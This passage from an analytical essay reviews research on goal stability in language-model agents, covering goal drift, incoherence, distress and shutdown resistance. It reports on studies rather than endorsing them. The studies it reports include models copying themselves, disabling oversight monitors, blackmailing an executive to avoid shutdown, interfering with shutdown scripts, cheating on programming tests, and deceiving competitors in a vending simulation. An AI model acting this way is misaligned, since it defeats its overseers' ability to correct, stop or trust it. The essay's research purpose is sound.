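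Preferences can also be consistent now and reverse later. GPT-4o's choices between money now and more money later fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, in which the value of a sum falls quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, if an agent values a reward n months away at its amount divided by 1 + 0.1n, $1,500 in six months is worth about $938 to it, so it takes $1,000 now. If both dates are a year later, the $1,000 is worth about $455 and the $1,500 about $536, so the agent plans to wait. When the year is up, it will take the $1,000 instead. People discount the future in much the same way, so the model has apparently acquired a human kind of inconsistency without human drives.

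The evidence is less clear when models have to reason at length. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that fail tend to make the same mistake each time or a different one. They split a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. The table shows simple examples in which the right answer is 10.

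| Answers on two attempts | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 13 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 8 and 12 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their mistakes varied more. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and about the same or worse on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

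*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes that the comparison may reflect the questions rather than the models. A long argument can make nearly any answer look plausible, while a short one can do so for only a few. The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation.

Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. An almost perfect model would count as highly incoherent if its few tiny errors were random. In a reply, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested the more precise term "cross-sample error-consistency". Another defended the main result, arguing that a model which fails differently each time is less likely to pursue a bad goal across many copies of itself.

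That is a reasonable point about safety, but scattered mistakes aren't the same as contradictory preferences. Hägele et al. and Mazeika et al. can both be right, because a model needs only one letter to choose between a parrot and a goldfish, but many steps to fix a program, and any of those steps can go wrong.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. An agent with the right goal can therefore still act erratically.

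### Whether their goals last

*Goal drift* is a model's tendency to depart from the goal in its instructions as a task goes on. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied it by having four models manage the investments of an imaginary firm. The *system prompt*, which holds the developer's standing instructions, gave the model the goal of either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. News articles and emails from unhappy investors then pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to change.

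The drift score compares this model with one that received no such pressure. If the unpressured model put 80% of its budget into the right stocks and the pressured one 60%, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran each test with 20 random seeds, which changed the details of the simulation. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for making profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for cutting emissions. The scores fell sharply when the prompt added that the stated goal was the model's one and only goal.

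So some of this drift may have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A human fund manager who received many complaints from investors might also conclude that her employer didn't want her to put profit above everything else.

In a harder test, the model had to pursue profit for a while so that it could cut emissions later, then recognise when to switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put its budget into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens. At worst, it was a little slow to sell the stocks it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

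Arike and colleagues then tested whether the drift came from distance from the instructions. They replaced the long first phase with a long message that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared, which suggests that distance wasn't the main cause. Next they kept the history but replaced the models' past replies with random sentences. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of what they had already written. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

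Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment using 10 seeds and newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. All the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction. In the hardest version, only GPT-5.1 always got back to the right goal within ten steps. Most of the others could identify the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

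Menon and colleagues used the same models in these conditions and changed only the record of earlier events. That is good evidence that this kind of drift comes from following a pattern in the text. A missing drive might make a model easier to distract in general, but it wouldn't explain why the same model drifts with one history and not with another. The researchers also tested a simulated emergency room, with only five seeds, and found that the influence of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting.

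Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions halfway through a run, without a message announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept making money. The version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The researchers count the failure to switch as drift, but a model that fails to switch has kept its original goal and has not responded properly to a reason for changing it.

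To study lasting goals, Mazeika and colleagues asked models about imagined futures in which the models' preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to such futures, especially when the preference was strong. This sounds like the realistic agent in the formal models, which protects its goal, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that models actively resist changes. The inherited drift is a reason for caution, because a system can state a preference for keeping its values and still lose track of its goal after reading another agent's mistakes.

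### Keeping a quantity within limits

Pihlakas and colleagues (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave language models tasks like those of the homeostatic agents. In some, the model had to keep one or more quantities near a target. In others, it had to divide its effort between goals that each brought diminishing returns. The models often did well at first, which suggests that they had understood the instructions. Some runs went well to the end, but in others the models later began to increase one quantity without limit and ignore the rest, and they usually didn't recover.

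This failure looks the most like the result of a missing drive of all these failures. Yoshida's simulated animal loses reward when it goes past a target, but a language model has only a sentence stating the target, and nothing corrects it when it overshoots.

But copying could produce the same behaviour. A model that has raised a quantity ten times in a row has ten examples of doing so in its context. Training may also have taught it that a higher score is normally better. The experiment shows that a model can stop keeping to a limit it understood, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

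### Distress, emotion concepts and the assistant character

Some models write as if in despair when a task goes badly. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) repeatedly rejected models' answers. Google's Gemma and Gemini models often produced text that sounded distressed, while models from other companies rarely did.

The researchers also tested versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo that hadn't yet been trained as assistants. All three expressed distress at similar rates, but assistant training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the others. The researchers then cut Gemma's highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3% by training it further on just 280 pairs of better and worse replies. This didn't reduce its ability or require an extra drive. So the despair probably came from human writing, and later training strengthened or weakened it.

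Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that match emotion words such as "calm" and "desperate". Artificially strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to cheat on programming tests that it couldn't pass honestly, while strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less likely to cheat.

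This matters for intact reward, because passing a test by cheating breaks the link between the score and the work it is supposed to measure. Emotion-like states can clearly affect what a model does, but here one of them made the problem worse. The experiment doesn't show that the model felt desperate, because a pattern that represents desperation in a character's speech could steer the model towards what a desperate person would do next.

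Models can also drift away from the assistant character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the internal activity of three openly available models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3) matched their usual activity as assistants. The models stayed close to the assistant character when discussing programming, but tended to drift from it in emotional conversations and ones about their own nature. This drift made harmful replies more likely. When the researchers kept the activity within its normal range, the models gave fewer harmful replies.

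That correction works a little like homeostasis, except that it regulates a character instead of a body. A designer can add it without knowing whether the model feels anything. But it makes the phrase "the model's goal" ambiguous, since the goal may belong to a character that the network doesn't always simulate.

### The dispute over self-preservation

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton believes that today's models already try to survive. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, published in April 2026, he makes the same argument as Omohundro did about the chess robot: any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals we gave it.

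The essay mainly objects to the evidence Hinton gave in a lecture, where he described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another computer. According to the essay, researchers at Apollo Research had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered, and had given it a company email explaining the planned shutdown and how the model could copy itself.

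That is a serious criticism of the story, since a model that follows such obvious hints hasn't shown that it would think of the plan on its own. But it doesn't refute Hinton's argument, which is about agents that have been given a goal. Chin reports that OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of Apollo's tests and to switch off the system monitoring it in about 5%. Without the strong instructions, it still tried to switch off the monitoring in under 1%. The prompt therefore explains most of the behaviour, but perhaps not all of it.

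Anthropic's tests have a similar weakness. Its researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and several models threatened to expose him. The researchers had removed less harmful options, and they said they had not seen this behaviour in real use.

Yet it isn't clear that the models were only playing along with a story. Claude resorted to blackmail more often when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. Chin also cites a follow-up in which Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The rate for more recent versions is at or near zero. A handful of stories would be unlikely to remove a deep need to survive,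 but could easily change how a character behaves.

In a simpler test, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown took priority. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped interfering when the prompt made the priority clear. When Palisade then strengthened its own instructions, resistance decreased in most models but did not disappear, and Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. Confusion therefore explains some models' behaviour much better than others'.

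Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when researchers told them they would never run again, which is hard to explain by either confusion or instrumental reasoning. A model whose only goal was to finish its maths problems would have no reason to resist a permanent shutdown more than a temporary one, since both would stop it from finishing. The models may have learned from human stories about death to treat a permanent ending as worse. This is speculation, but it fits the way training on different stories changed Claude's behaviour.

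Mitchell, whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, rejects the assumption behind Hinton's argument. She argues that a person sent for a cup of coffee doesn't start by gathering all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them. This is a good reply to the most extreme predictions. But that person might step around someone blocking the café door, and an agent could interfere with a shutdown through an equally small action. People also have many other goals, which make it unreasonable to go to great lengths for coffee.

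The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further, arguing that an AI would care about surviving only if it had something like a body, with parts that depended on one another and could fail unless the AI acted. He imagines a robot that loses skills when it doesn't practise them but overheats when it does. If you asked it to do a job, it might ask to do it tomorrow instead. A language model's replies neither maintain nor damage the network that produces them.

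Di Paolo may be right about what it takes to *care*. His robot would protect itself even if it had nothing to do, whereas Omohundro's has a reason to protect itself only while it has games to win. The models tested so far don't behave exactly like either robot, because their behaviour depends so much on wording and training. But the experiments show that a system can interfere with its own shutdown without a body or any evolved fear of death.

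### What training rewards

Chin mentions another explanation from Palisade. Developers often train models on maths and programming problems and reward them mainly for the right final answer, which might teach a model to get round whatever stands in its way, including an instruction. Interference with a shutdown would then be a side effect of learning to finish tasks.

The vending experiments give this explanation some support. In the contest between three models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. It was still trying to run its business, and breaking the deal could bring it more customers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved deceptively in the simulation, that Opus 4.8 behaved better, and that Claude Fable 5 was worse than Opus 4.8. The company, which created the test, thinks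 that models misbehave when their training has rewarded it and then find ways to justify what they did. These successive versions of Claude presumably all lack the same drives, so the differences between them fit an explanation based on training better than one based on missing drives.

In 2026, AI companies also disclosed several real incidents in which agents went well beyond their assigned tasks. Such an agent is actively pursuing a goal. That goal may be steady while the limits its developers intended have too little influence on what the agent does. In a human, conscience might supply those limits, so Byrnes could call this a missing social drive. But a reward that punished overstepping could also supply them, and in a machine there might be no difference between such a reward and a social drive.

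### An experiment that would separate the causes

Most of these studies compare models that differ in size, training and much else. To find out why long tasks go wrong, researchers could take one model that sometimes breaks down and test it on several versions of the same year-long business task, each designed to remove one possible cause.

| Change | Cause it would remove |
|---|---|
| Show an accurate list of the goal, stock, cash and orders at every step | Poor memory |
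| Replace the model's past replies with a short, neutral summary | Copying its own earlier text |
| Train it further on rewards for honest results over the whole year | Faulty training rewards |
| Train it further to keep several internal quantities within limits | Missing drives |

The last version needs a control, because extra training of any kind might help. A second copy of the model should get the same amount of practice and have access to the same internal quantities, but be rewarded only for doing its task. If the copy with needs broke down less often, including on unfamiliar tasks, that would be evidence that built-in drives make an agent steadier. If both copies did equally well, the practice would explain the improvement.

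Five runs of each version wouldn't be enough to show whether a change reduces breakdowns. If a change cut the rate of breakdowns from 40% to 20%, you would expect two breakdowns in five runs before the change and one in five after it, and that difference could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 80 runs of each version.

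Removing a model's past replies would also leave intact everything it had learned from human writing. Researchers could test the influence of that writing by training two models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text without stories of despair or of machines that refuse to be switched off. If only the model trained on ordinary text wrote panicked replies about a late delivery, or resisted shutdown more when told that it would never run again, the stories would be the likely cause.
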